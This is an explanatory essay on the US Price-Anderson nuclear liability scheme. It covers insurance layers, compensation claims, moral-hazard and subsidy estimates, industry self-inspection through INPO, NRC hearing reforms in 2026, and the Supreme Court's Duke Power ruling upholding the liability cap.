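For most small power reactors, the NRC calculates the required insurance by multiplying the reactor's maximum heat output in kilowatts by $185, then by a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on how many people live nearby. A reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat in a thinly populated area would need $46.3 million of cover. In a crowded area the formula would give $92.5 million, but the rules cap the requirement at $74 million. The government would provide the next $486 million, up to the old limit of $560 million.

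Commercial operators pay very little for this promise. The Act sets a fee of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat, so the 250,000-kilowatt reactor in the thinly populated area would pay $7,500 a year for a $500 million indemnity. Private insurers charge an average of about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover at a site with a single large reactor. They should charge more, because they are covering a bigger reactor and would have to pay from the first dollar of damage, but the difference is still very large.

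The 100-megawatt threshold could produce odd results because it applies to each reactor rather than to the whole plant. The American company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The full plant could generate 462 megawatts, but victims of an accident there could collect no more than $560 million. TerraPower's planned plant in Wyoming will generate 345 megawatts from a single reactor, so victims of an accident there would have access to the $16.3 billion fund.

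Congress made another exception in 2005 for reactors that generate 100 to 300 megawatts each. Two or more at one site count as a single reactor if together they generate no more than 1,300 megawatts. The operator of six 120-megawatt reactors at one site would therefore owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of $995.6 million.

A small reactor usually contains less radioactive material than a large one, which is a reason to require less insurance. But size doesn't explain why the limit has stayed at $560 million since 1957, even though prices had risen about ninefold by 2019. The NRC could require more insurance from operators of small reactors and has been studying how to do so.

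### How victims would claim

A reactor accident might involve the company that runs the reactor, the firm that designed it, the maker of a faulty pump and the contractor who installed it. Under ordinary law, victims might have to sue all of them and work out who was to blame. Price-Anderson directs claims to the operator instead. The operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums cover anyone who may be legally responsible, so a victim needs to bring only one claim.

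This also answers the suppliers' complaint from the 1950s that a single pump could bankrupt the company that made it. And it helps insurers, who can put all the cover they will offer into one policy for the site instead of dividing it among dozens of suppliers. But a supplier whose carelessness caused the accident may pay the victims nothing.

In 1966 Congress made claims easier to win. If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", broadly a severe release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its usual legal defences. It cannot argue that it took proper care, or that the victim was partly to blame. A victim has to prove only the injury or property damage, the size of the loss, and that radioactive material from the accident caused it.

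The third can be very hard to prove. Someone who develops leukaemia 15 years after an accident may have no way to show that radiation caused it. The Act does at least let such people sue within three years of when they knew, or reasonably could have known, about both the illness and its cause. The 1966 law had also allowed operators to reject claims brought more than ten years after the accident. Congress extended this limit to 20 years in 1975 and abolished it in 1988.

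Cases go to the federal court for the district where the accident happened. If the judge finds that claims may exceed the limit, insurers and operators cannot pay out more than 15% of the fund, about $2.4 billion, without the court's permission. The court then approves a plan for dividing the rest, including money for illnesses that may not appear for years. Without such a plan, people who lost houses could empty the fund before people with cancer knew they were ill. Court-approved legal costs come out of the same fund.

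According to the NRC, all property and liability insurance policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, because Price-Anderson covers them. A homeowner's policy would therefore pay nothing if fallout made the house uninhabitable, even if the Price-Anderson fund ran short.

Operators must separately carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each reactor site, but this pays to stabilise and clean up the plant. The NRC introduced the requirement after Three Mile Island because it worried that an operator might not be able to afford the work.

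### The one serious test

Three Mile Island is the only major accident for which Americans have relied on the scheme. Private insurers had $140 million of cover in 1979. They were ready to help by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unused money. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

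The last of the lawsuits ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The insurers paid about $71 million in total. The NRC's draft divides this into $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses, so about 40% of the money went on handling and fighting claims. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million.

This is good evidence that insurers can get cash to evacuees quickly, but it is a poor guide to how they would cope with a catastrophe, because the containment at Three Mile Island largely held and the NRC found no detectable effects on anyone's health. Between 1957 and 2018, American Nuclear Insurers handled claims of about $522 million from 243 alleged incidents. No accident has exceeded the insurance layer, so no operator has yet had to pay a retrospective premium.

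### Forty more years

The government's authority to bring new reactors into the scheme will expire unless Congress renews it. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate, so an expiry would mainly affect companies planning to build new ones.

In its 2021 report, the NRC recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains that companies were beginning to introduce new kinds of reactor, and the agency thought Congress should review the Act once more was known about them. In 2024 Congress instead extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The NRC's next full report is due at the end of 2061. Congress can change the law at any time, but it no longer has a deadline approaching that would make it reconsider.

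The longer extension gives investors more certainty about plants that may run for 60 years or more. It also commits the country to the arrangement before anyone has much experience with the reactors it is meant to encourage.

### Sharing the cost with other countries

The United States also belongs to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which came into force in 2015. Each member must have a national compensation scheme broadly like Price-Anderson, and members contribute extra money if an accident in a member country causes enough damage. After an American accident, the treaty would add about $57 million, or roughly a third of 1% of the domestic fund.

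The shared rules matter more than the money because an American company selling pumps abroad wants assurance that foreign victims will claim against the reactor's operator, not the company. In return for that protection, Congress decided that American suppliers should pay the country's contributions after accidents abroad. The Department of Energy began working on a formula for dividing the bill among suppliers in 2007 and had not finished it by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

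India recently made a choice similar to the one Congress made in the 1950s. Until 2025, only the government and its companies could run nuclear plants there. The SHANTI Act, passed in December 2025, allows private Indian companies to build, own and operate them. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* reports that the government published draft licensing rules in August 2026.

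The operator must compensate victims even if it did nothing wrong, up to a limit that depends on the size of the reactor. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025), a summary of the bill as introduced, lists limits from 1 billion to 30 billion rupees, or very roughly $11 million to $330 million. The central government is responsible for damage above the operator's limit. But *SHANTI Act, 2025* (Acuity Law, 2026) gives an overall ceiling of 300 million special drawing rights per accident. Special drawing rights are an international accounting unit, and 300 million of them are worth a little over $400 million.

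India has therefore adopted a scheme close to the American one of 1957, with a modest private layer, a government layer and a cap on the total. It has no equivalent of the retrospective premiums that now supply nearly all of the American fund, and with few private operators, such premiums could not raise much. ThePrint also reports that, under the bill, an operator would owe nothing if an exceptionally severe natural disaster caused the accident.

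India's lawmakers also narrowed an operator's right, under a 2010 law, to recover its costs from a company that sold it defective equipment. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* describes that right as a barrier to investment and out of line with international practice. The new law removes it unless the operator has written it into the contract or somebody caused the accident deliberately.

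## Does the liability cap make operators less careful?

The cap probably weakens an operator's financial reasons to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody has measured whether it makes reactors less safe. Even without a cap, no company could pay more than it owns. A meltdown would also destroy the operator's own plant, and the NRC, insurers and other nuclear companies all inspect its operations.

### Why a cap might weaken care

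Suppose a new cooling system would prevent one $200 billion accident in every 100,000 years of running a reactor. On average it would save $2 million a year ($200 billion ÷ 100,000), so it would be worth installing at a cost of $1 million a year. But if the owner's liability were capped at $16.3 billion, the system would save the owner only $163,000 a year, and a company that cared only about profit would not buy it. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because somebody else bears part of the loss.

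Liability gives a reactor's owner even less reason to buy the cooling system than this suggests, because insurers and the other operators would pay most of the $16.3 billion. A company with one reactor would owe at most $165.9 million after its own accident, so the system would save it about $1,700 a year in liability.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), point out that a cap affects behaviour during an accident as well as before it, because once the damage passes the cap, the operator owes nothing more if the accident gets worse. They add that a cap makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, which encourages companies to build too many reactors.

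### What would happen without a cap

Suppose a company has one reactor, $10 billion of other assets and $500 million of insurance, and its reactor has an accident that causes $200 billion of damage. Even without the cap, the company could not pay the full damages that a court could order. A company in this position is called judgment-proof, and the threat of those damages does not fully deter it.

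| | Unlimited liability, no shared fund | Price-Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can collect | $10.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| The company itself pays | $10 billion, which is everything it has | $165.9 million |

The victims do better under Price-Anderson (first row), but the company has much more to lose without it (second row). Rothwell (2002), in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?*, relied on the first comparison. According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, he argued that a firm in a hazardous business normally buys what insurance it can and risks only its own value beyond that, so the public gets more from Price-Anderson than from ordinary liability. This is a good reply to the claim that the Act cheats victims, but it does not answer the complaint about carelessness, which depends on how much the company has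 to lose.

Congress could also keep the shared fund and let victims pursue the operator for the rest. In this example, victims would collect about $26 billion, and the company would again stand to lose everything. The judgment-proof problem therefore supports having a shared fund, but not capping what the operator owes on top of it. The cap needs another justification, such as the fear that nobody would build reactors without one. Even without a cap, companies could avoid much of the extra liability by putting each reactor in a subsidiary that owned little else.

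Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a cap set well above what a company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, is better than unlimited liability, which in practice stops at bankruptcy. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without some limit. Japan's experience supports part of this argument, since unlimited liability neither prevented the Fukushima accident nor spared the government from helping to pay for it.

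### How much damage the cap leaves out

Analysts usually measure the cap's value to operators by estimating the damage that nobody is obliged to pay for:

*Uncovered cost per reactor per year = accident frequency × average damage above the cap*

A $200 billion accident would exceed the $16.3 billion cap by $183.7 billion. If each reactor had a one in a million chance of such an accident each year, the uncovered cost would average about $184,000 per reactor per year. If the chance were one in 100,000, it would average about $1.84 million. A reactor at the NRC's core damage benchmark of one in 10,000 per year would have a one in 100,000 chance of a large release each year if containment failed in one out of ten core damage accidents, although many large releases would cost less than $200 billion.

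For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, even $1.84 million a year adds only about 0.02 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions. Ten times as many accidents would mean ten times the uncovered cost. Doubling the damage from an accident can more than double the uncovered cost, because only damage above the cap counts. A $20 billion accident exceeds the cap by $3.7 billion, while a $40 billion accident exceeds it by $23.7 billion, more than six times as much.

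The same calculation gives an upper limit on the extra care that unlimited liability could produce. If uncovered damage averages $1.84 million a year, an operator liable for all of it would spend at most that much each year to eliminate the risk, assuming it weighed only average costs. This is a small sum for a large power station. If severe accidents are ten times as likely as assumed, the limit rises to $18.4 million a year, which could pay for many engineers.

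### Why the published estimates disagree

Economists have tried to estimate accident frequency from insurance premiums. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) fitted a curve that gave the probability of accidents of every size. They based it on the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. Using the curve, they estimated that the average damage above the cap was $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

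In a comment on that article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out that insurers would pay for the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. Dubin and Rothwell had mistakenly assumed that insurers would pay only for accidents causing less than $160 million of damage in total. Some of the premium therefore covered large accidents, which implied fewer small ones than Dubin and Rothwell had thought. Correcting the mistake cut their estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

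The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008), a chapter of its study of nuclear power, used engineering studies instead of insurance prices. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and inferred injuries and property damage from a federal study of a hypothetical release at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. Its estimate was about $600,000 per reactor per year.

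| Estimate | Liability cap at the time | Uncovered cost per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | about $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | about $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | about $10 billion | $0.6 million |

The figures are in dollars of different years, and a higher cap leaves less damage uncovered, but this explains only part of the hundredfold range. The insurance method extrapolates from the price of insuring losses up to $160 million to losses a thousand times larger. The corrected calculation assumed an 8 in 10 million chance per year of an accident costing at least $10 billion. Even after allowing 30% for insurers' overheads, the cost of those accidents would have to exceed the cap by about $2 trillion on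 average for the uncovered cost to reach $2.3 million a year. That excess is ten times the higher estimate for Fukushima. No insurer has experience of losses that large, so the $2.3 million figure comes mostly from the shape of the curve used to extrapolate.

A Canadian version of the calculation has a similar problem. Heyes and Liston-Heyes report estimates for a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, that range from 0.67 million to 208 million Canadian dollars a year across ten combinations of assumptions about the worst possible accident. Raising the cost of that accident from $10 billion to $100 billion increased the estimate elevenfold. Keeping the cost at $10 billion and making the accident ten times as likely increased it by only 11%, although one would expect about a tenfold rise.

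Anthony Heyes later disowned much of this work. In the magazine *Regulation* (2002), he admitted, "I know squat about nuclear power", and said he did not think his own number was closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's. The method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the real odds and sets the premium accordingly, and Heyes doubted that anybody there knew them. He guessed that the subsidy might be anywhere between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, this would be roughly $40 million to $2.4 billion a year. Only the largest estimate in the table is high enough to fall within that range.

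The Congressional Budget Office's figure of $600,000 a year is also inconsistent with its own example. A $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years costs an average of $15,000 a year. The office does not explain the difference. It did warn readers not to treat the estimate as precise, and calculated that even $6 million a year would raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by only 1%. Its method also has the weaknesses of the plant risk assessments it relies on.

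The simple calculation for a $200 billion accident is no more accurate than these studies, but readers can see its assumptions and change them. It suggests that the cap is worth little per kilowatt-hour unless catastrophic accidents are much more likely than the NRC believes.

Heyes thought the industry's behaviour suggested that the subsidy was not trivial. Companies lobbied hard to renew the Act, and Vice President Dick Cheney said that without it "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants". Companies might lobby this hard for a small subsidy because investors may pay to avoid a small chance of losing everything, even if the average loss is low. Suppliers also value the rule that directs claims to the operator, and the subsidy estimates do not include that benefit.

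### What an operator loses anyway

An operator has a large financial stake in preventing a meltdown even if it pays its neighbours no compensation. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost $973 million, nearly six times the maximum retrospective premiums that the owner of one reactor would now owe. The owner also loses the reactor and the income from the electricity it would have sold.

These losses follow any serious core damage, even if the containment holds and nobody outside is hurt. Suppose a meltdown would cost the owner $5 billion in cleanup, equipment and lost sales. With one meltdown every 10,000 years, that would average $500,000 a year, about a quarter of the $1.84 million a year that the cap leaves uncovered if one meltdown in ten causes $200 billion of damage outside the plant. The owner therefore has a real reason to prevent a meltdown, though a weaker one than society has.

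The prospect of losing the reactor gives its owner much less reason to limit the harm from a meltdown than to prevent one. Once the core has melted, the reactor is worthless whether or not radioactive material escapes, so a stronger containment building would protect the neighbours without saving the owner much money. The operator's own losses may have replaced liability as a reason to prevent meltdowns, but the NRC has had to require most of the equipment that protects people outside the plant.

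Operators also insure their plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they can buy far more cover for on-site damage and lost business than the industry says is available for harm to other people. Insuring against its own losses leaves an operator with less to lose in an accident, so it can also make the operator less careful unless the insurer insists on good maintenance.

### Insurers as inspectors

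Insurers can make a plant safer by charging risky customers more and by telling customers what to fix. Trout reports that nuclear insurers regularly send specialist engineers to inspect plants, and that the American Nuclear Insurers pool gives operators its inspection reports and recommendations. Operators cannot switch to a more lenient insurer, because only this pool sells the cover that their licences require.

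Insurance by itself makes a company less careful, because someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions improve care by more than the cover weakens it. He thinks this is most likely for catastrophes, which companies tend to underestimate and could not pay for anyway. Critics have documented insurers who underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. Trout has a commercial interest in the idea because he works for a company that insures AI, but he takes these failures seriously.

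Reactor insurers' financial interest in preventing damage also stops at the limit of their policy. American Nuclear Insurers would lose $500 million whether an accident caused $500 million of damage or $200 billion. It has good reason to prevent both, but no financial reason to spend more to keep a large accident from becoming a catastrophe.

### Paying for other companies' accidents

Retrospective premiums give operators a reason to worry about reactors they do not own. Suppose each operating reactor had a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to use up the whole fund. A company with one reactor would pay an average of about $154,000 a year for accidents at the other 93 reactors and less than $2,000 for accidents at its own. A company with 20 reactors would pay an average of about $2.5 million a year for accidents at other companies' reactors and about $660,000 for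 accidents at its own.

A large company would therefore gain from making its competitors safer. But a careless operator owes no more per reactor than a careful one. And if one company pays to improve another's plant, every other company shares the benefit, so each may wait for somebody else to act.

*How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* (1990), a student note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, makes the related criticism that operators' yearly costs do not reflect how dangerous their plants are, because retrospective premiums fall due only after an accident. An ordinary insurer might lower a company's bill the year after it replaced a worn pump, but operators have no yearly bill for retrospective premiums that could be lowered in this way.

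### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Companies can overcome this problem by paying for inspections together. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and spreads good practice. It has no legal power to close a reactor.

Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all the nuclear companies. Trout, who draws on the book, reports that Rees and others found INPO very effective. When one utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

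This case is strong evidence that INPO could force change at a company whose managers resisted it, but weaker evidence that INPO made the whole industry safer. One dramatic case cannot show how many problems inspectors missed or how many the companies would have fixed anyway. INPO also went to the NRC, so the managers faced more than their colleagues' disapproval.

Rees did not treat peer pressure as a complete substitute for government. He and Neil Gunningham linked the industry's success to peer pressure, a shared dependence on fragile public trust, and the constant threat that regulators would act. If the NRC had been unable to punish anyone, a utility might have found INPO's criticism much easier to ignore.

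### Insurance, regulation or peer pressure?

Every large American reactor is subject to all of these influences, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to safety. They are also linked, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to belong to INPO. If a plant improves after an INPO inspection, the improvement might reflect its managers' pride, the risk of losing insurance or the fear of an NRC order.

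Insurance does not seem to have started INPO's inspections. When the utilities founded INPO, an accident elsewhere could cost them at most $5 million per reactor in retrospective premiums. By the time Congress raised the premium in 1988, INPO had been inspecting plants for years. The companies were apparently much more worried about the public and the government than about the premium. Insurance may since have made it harder for a reluctant company to leave INPO.

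Regulation also left companies some freedom to economise on safety. In the 1990s, opponents of Canada's liability cap, including the City of Toronto, challenged it in court. Ralph Winter, an economist at the University of Toronto, testified that a memo from the utility Ontario Hydro showed the company still had discretion over safety under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more on it. Winter was confident that limited liability made accidents more likely, but said he could not estimate by how much. In *Regulation*, Heyes likewise found almost no hard evidence on the size of the effect, and thought the cap left the NRC with the job of stopping operators from skimping on safety.

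Researchers could learn more by comparing the records of individual plants under the same NRC rules, to see whether criticisms from insurers or INPO predict which plants later have trouble. INPO normally keeps its evaluations confidential. This may encourage plant staff to speak openly to its inspectors, but it also prevents people living nearby from reading the industry's own assessment of the plant.

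## What can people who never agreed to the risk contest?

People who live near a proposed reactor can read most of the company's licence application and ask the NRC for a hearing on it. At the hearing they can argue that the plant would break the agency's rules. They have no right to refuse the risk, and they cannot use the hearing to argue that the rules allow too much of it.

### How a resident gets a hearing

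The Atomic Energy Act entitles anyone "whose interest may be affected" by a licence to a hearing on request. Suppose a company applies to build a reactor ten miles from a woman's house. To get a hearing, she must first show standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. She can do this easily, because the NRC normally presumes that people living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor have standing. Someone who dislikes nuclear power but lives 300 miles away would probably fail to show it.

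She must also submit at least one contention, a specific claim that something is wrong with the application. It must concern a matter that the NRC has to settle before granting the licence, and she must support it with facts or expert opinion. A general claim that the reactor is dangerous would be rejected, but a claim that one section of the application underestimates flooding at the site, backed by a hydrologist's report, might be admitted. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, typically a lawyer and two technical experts, makes that decision. If it admits the contention, she becomes a party to the case and can present evidence.

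At the hearing, she can contest whether this plant meets the standard of adequate protection, but she cannot challenge the NRC's regulations unless the agency grants her a waiver. If the regulations require the plant to withstand a certain flood and she thinks it should withstand a larger one, she has to petition the NRC to change the rule for everybody. She also has to pay for her own experts.

### Faster hearings from December 2026

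Contested hearings have often taken years. Congress asked for faster hearings in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish licensing decisions within 12 to 18 months (Executive Order 14300). The NRC proposed new hearing rules in March 2026 and published the final version on 3 November. The new rules apply to cases it announces from 3 December.

National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes the NRC's changes to its procedures as the most significant since 2004. The NRC expects hearings on new reactors and licence renewals to take about 11 to 13.5 months. The simplest cases, such as some small increases in a plant's power, should take less than six.

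The biggest change for objectors is that hearings will start earlier. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), hearings used to wait until the NRC's staff had finished their technical review, but will now begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. The agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, told reporters that a hearing would end no later than the staff's review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

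An early hearing could help the woman with the flood contention. If the board agrees with her in the first few months, the company can change the design before it has spent much on the plant. But she would have to argue without the staff's finished safety evaluation, which might have supported her. Each case also has a target completion date. If the staff discover a new problem after that date, she can raise it only by meeting the stricter test for reopening a closed case.

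The NRC did not change who has standing or raise the basic standard for contentions. Objectors must now identify the legal requirement they think the application fails to meet, and say whether the company has left something out or dealt with it badly. The agency dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers, which would have been hard on small local groups. It also dropped a proposal to make both sides argue the merits of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it.

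### The hearing that happens when nobody objects

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on every application to build a power reactor, even if nobody contests it. After the dispute over the Lake Erie reactor, Congress added this requirement in the same 1957 law that capped liability.

Nobody argues against the company at these mandatory hearings. Exchange Monitor (2026) describes them as meetings held after the staff's technical review to confirm that it was adequate. The commissioners questioned the staff and the company in public, which let neighbours hear the reasoning but not dispute it.

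In June 2026 the NRC moved the mandatory hearing to the early stages of its review. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that a 1957 congressional study had called for letting members of the public give their views early without bringing a formal case, and that the change would give staff more time for the review. A rule that took effect in May had already removed the specific environmental findings that the hearing used to produce. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) points out that the Act requires these hearings but does not lay down their format or purpose, so the NRC could change a great deal by itself, but Congress would have to amend the Act to abolish them.

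Residents should find it easier to speak at the new hearings, and may do so early enough to influence the review. But the public loses an occasion when the commissioners had to examine the finished safety case openly, and nobody can test the staff's conclusions at an early hearing, before the staff have reached them.

### Who can take the NRC to court

Someone who loses before the NRC can ask a federal appeals court to review the licence only if they were a party to the licensing case. The Supreme Court enforced this rule in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a dispute about a private storage site for used reactor fuel in western Texas. Neither challenger counted as a party. The state had sent the NRC comments opposing the site. Fasken Land and Minerals, which owns land in the area, had tried to join the case, but the NRC had rejected its contentions.

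A federal appeals court nevertheless heard Texas and Fasken's challenge and cancelled the licence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that Texas had not become a party by sending comments, and that Fasken could challenge only the NRC's refusal to admit it as a party, which it had already done without success. The justices therefore did not decide whether the NRC had the power to license the storage site. In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Texas and Fasken had taken part in the agency's proceedings and should count as parties.

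The same rule applies to reactors. It prevents people from ignoring the NRC's process and then asking judges to start again, which is a reasonable aim. But it also means that if a board rejects all of the woman's contentions and the courts uphold that ruling, she cannot then argue that the licence is unlawful.

When parties do reach court, judges are reluctant to second-guess the NRC on technical questions. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit considered the agency's refusal to look further into how climate change might affect severe accidents. The court said it had to defer to that judgement if it was reasonable, according to another of the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* articles (2026).

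### What a state can refuse

The woman might do better to lobby her state legislature before any company applies. In 1976 California banned new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could make that decision.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the ban. It held that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government but left states their traditional power to decide whether they need a power station and what it should cost. California said its concern was economic. If plants had nowhere to send their waste, their storage might fill up and force them to close, leaving customers to pay for reactors that no longer produced electricity. The Court accepted this explanation without investigating whether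 legislators were really worried about accidents.

A state can therefore keep reactors out if it gives an economic reason, but it would lose in court if it openly banned them as too dangerous. Two justices, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, thought instead that a state should be free to refuse a reactor because of its dangers, although it could not tell the operator how to build one safely.

The distinction makes some sense. If fifty states each set their own rules on pumps and pipes, reactors could become very hard to build, and perhaps no safer. Deciding whether to have a reactor at all is different, because a state's voters would have to live with the remaining risk. The ruling lets their representatives refuse a reactor, but not on safety grounds, which may be their main reason for refusing.

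### Fear of an accident

Another case concerned people who had lived through the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which destroyed one of the plant's two reactors. When the owner wanted to restart the other, a local group called People Against Nuclear Energy told the NRC that a restart would cause residents severe anxiety and damage the surrounding communities. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, and the group argued that the NRC had to study these harms too.

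The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Act covers effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. Damage to mental health could qualify if, for example, noise from a new airport caused it. But a risk of an accident is not a physical change, so the NRC did not have to study the distress of living with that risk. The reactor restarted in 1985.

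A rule that counted fear would let opponents strengthen their case against any project by frightening more people, and it would require agencies to separate fear from political disagreement. But these residents had good reason to be afraid, since the governor had advised some of them to leave only four years earlier. The Court said that the environmental review did not have to include their distress, without calling it imaginary or unimportant. The NRC's safety review, which deals with radiation and equipment, did not cover it either.

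A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would generally limit its environmental reviews to effects that it has legal authority to prevent, mostly those of radiation. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026), showing that an effect would not have happened without the licence would no longer be enough to include it in a review. The NRC would also stop publishing draft reviews for public comment. Commenting did not give Texas a right to sue, but it is the easiest way for residents to raise an objection with the agency, because they do not need standing or an expert.

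### The neighbours who challenged the cap

In 1973 the Carolina Environmental Study Group challenged the nuclear liability cap instead of a plant's licence. Together with a labour organisation and 40 people who lived near Duke Power's planned McGuire and Catawba plants in the Carolinas, it asked a federal court to declare the Price-Anderson Act, which sets the cap, unconstitutional. The cap was then $560 million, which the plaintiffs claimed would cover only about 2.5% of the losses from a disaster. It is now about $16.3 billion.

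James McMillan, a district judge in North Carolina, heard four days of evidence in the case and toured McGuire. Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) reproduces his judgment. The NRC's 1975 safety study had estimated that each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. It put the chance of an accident with 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion of property damage at one in a billion. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who testified for the neighbours, thought the study underestimated the chance of a core melt about tenfold. The Environmental Protection Agency had also criticised the study for understating the risk.

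McMillan refused to choose between these numbers, writing that "the court is not a bookie." He found that damage above $560 million was a real possibility on either side's odds. He also found that Duke probably could not finish and run the plants without the cap, because suppliers and investors would not take part. Much of his evidence came from the industry's own appeals to Congress in 1956 and 1975.

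He held that the cap violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which protects people from arbitrary government interference with their lives, liberty and property. He reasoned that the amount victims could recover bore no rational relation to what they might lose, that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, and that it gave victims nothing worthwhile in exchange for the rights it took away.

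### How the Supreme Court answered

In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed McMillan's ruling. All nine justices voted to reverse, but three thought the courts should not have decided the case. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the other six, who upheld the cap.

Burger's choice of legal test largely determined the result. The neighbours wanted the Court to examine the cap closely because their lives and homes were at stake. Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which judges strike down only if Congress has acted arbitrarily or irrationally. He said the seriousness of the consequences was "all the more reason" to defer to Congress.

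McMillan had objected that an accident could do many times $560 million of damage. Burger replied that Congress had chosen the figure as a starting point, not as an estimate of the worst case. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary when nobody knew how much damage an accident might do. Experts thought claims above the limit were extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to act if they occurred. This is a fair defence of setting a limit without a precise calculation. But it would justify a much lower limit almost as well, so the Court also needed to show that victims received something of value.

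Burger answered the concern about irresponsibility by observing that the cap did not loosen the NRC's licensing review, and that the utility itself might suffer the largest losses in an accident and could go bankrupt. McMillan had already accepted that Duke had strong reasons to be careful, and had argued only that the cap weakened them. The Court showed that operators would still have reasons to avoid an accident, but did not address whether the cap weakened those reasons.

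The argument over what victims received was more evenly balanced. Congress had required operators to give up most of their legal defences after a major accident. McMillan thought this was worth very little, because courts in North Carolina already held people strictly liable for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, meaning they had to pay even if they had been careful. He expected them to apply the same rule to reactors. Burger answered that no court had yet decided such a case, and that strict liability has exceptions, so an operator might escape it by blaming, for instance, an earthquake or a saboteur.

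In his better argument, Burger compared the money available from Duke and private insurance with the $560 million that the Act guaranteed. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the country's largest utilities, could pay no more than about $200 million in claims before it became insolvent. Private insurance would add $140 million, bringing the total to about $340 million.

Suppose an accident caused $5.6 billion of damage. Under the Act, a family that lost a $100,000 house would get about $10,000. Without the Act, the family would get about $6,000 from Duke and its insurers, plus anything it could win from the companies that supplied the plant. It might even get nothing if other families sued first and used up the money, whereas the Act let a court divide the fund fairly. The scheme therefore probably helped accident victims, although they would still lose most of what they were owed.

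### The choice of comparison

That calculation compares an accident under the Act with an accident without it. The neighbours wanted to compare an accident under the Act with no accident at all, since McMillan had found that the plants at Catawba and McGuire would probably not exist without the Act. They saw little benefit in a promise of $10,000 for a ruined house if the same law had made the ruin possible.

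The Supreme Court accepted McMillan's finding when it decided the neighbours could sue. The plants would heat nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and striking down the cap would probably prevent both. But the Court refused to use the same finding when it considered what victims received in exchange. It said the neighbours had never had a right "to be free of nuclear power". Before 1957 they had only the right to sue for any harm a reactor caused them, and the Act replaced that right with a fund.

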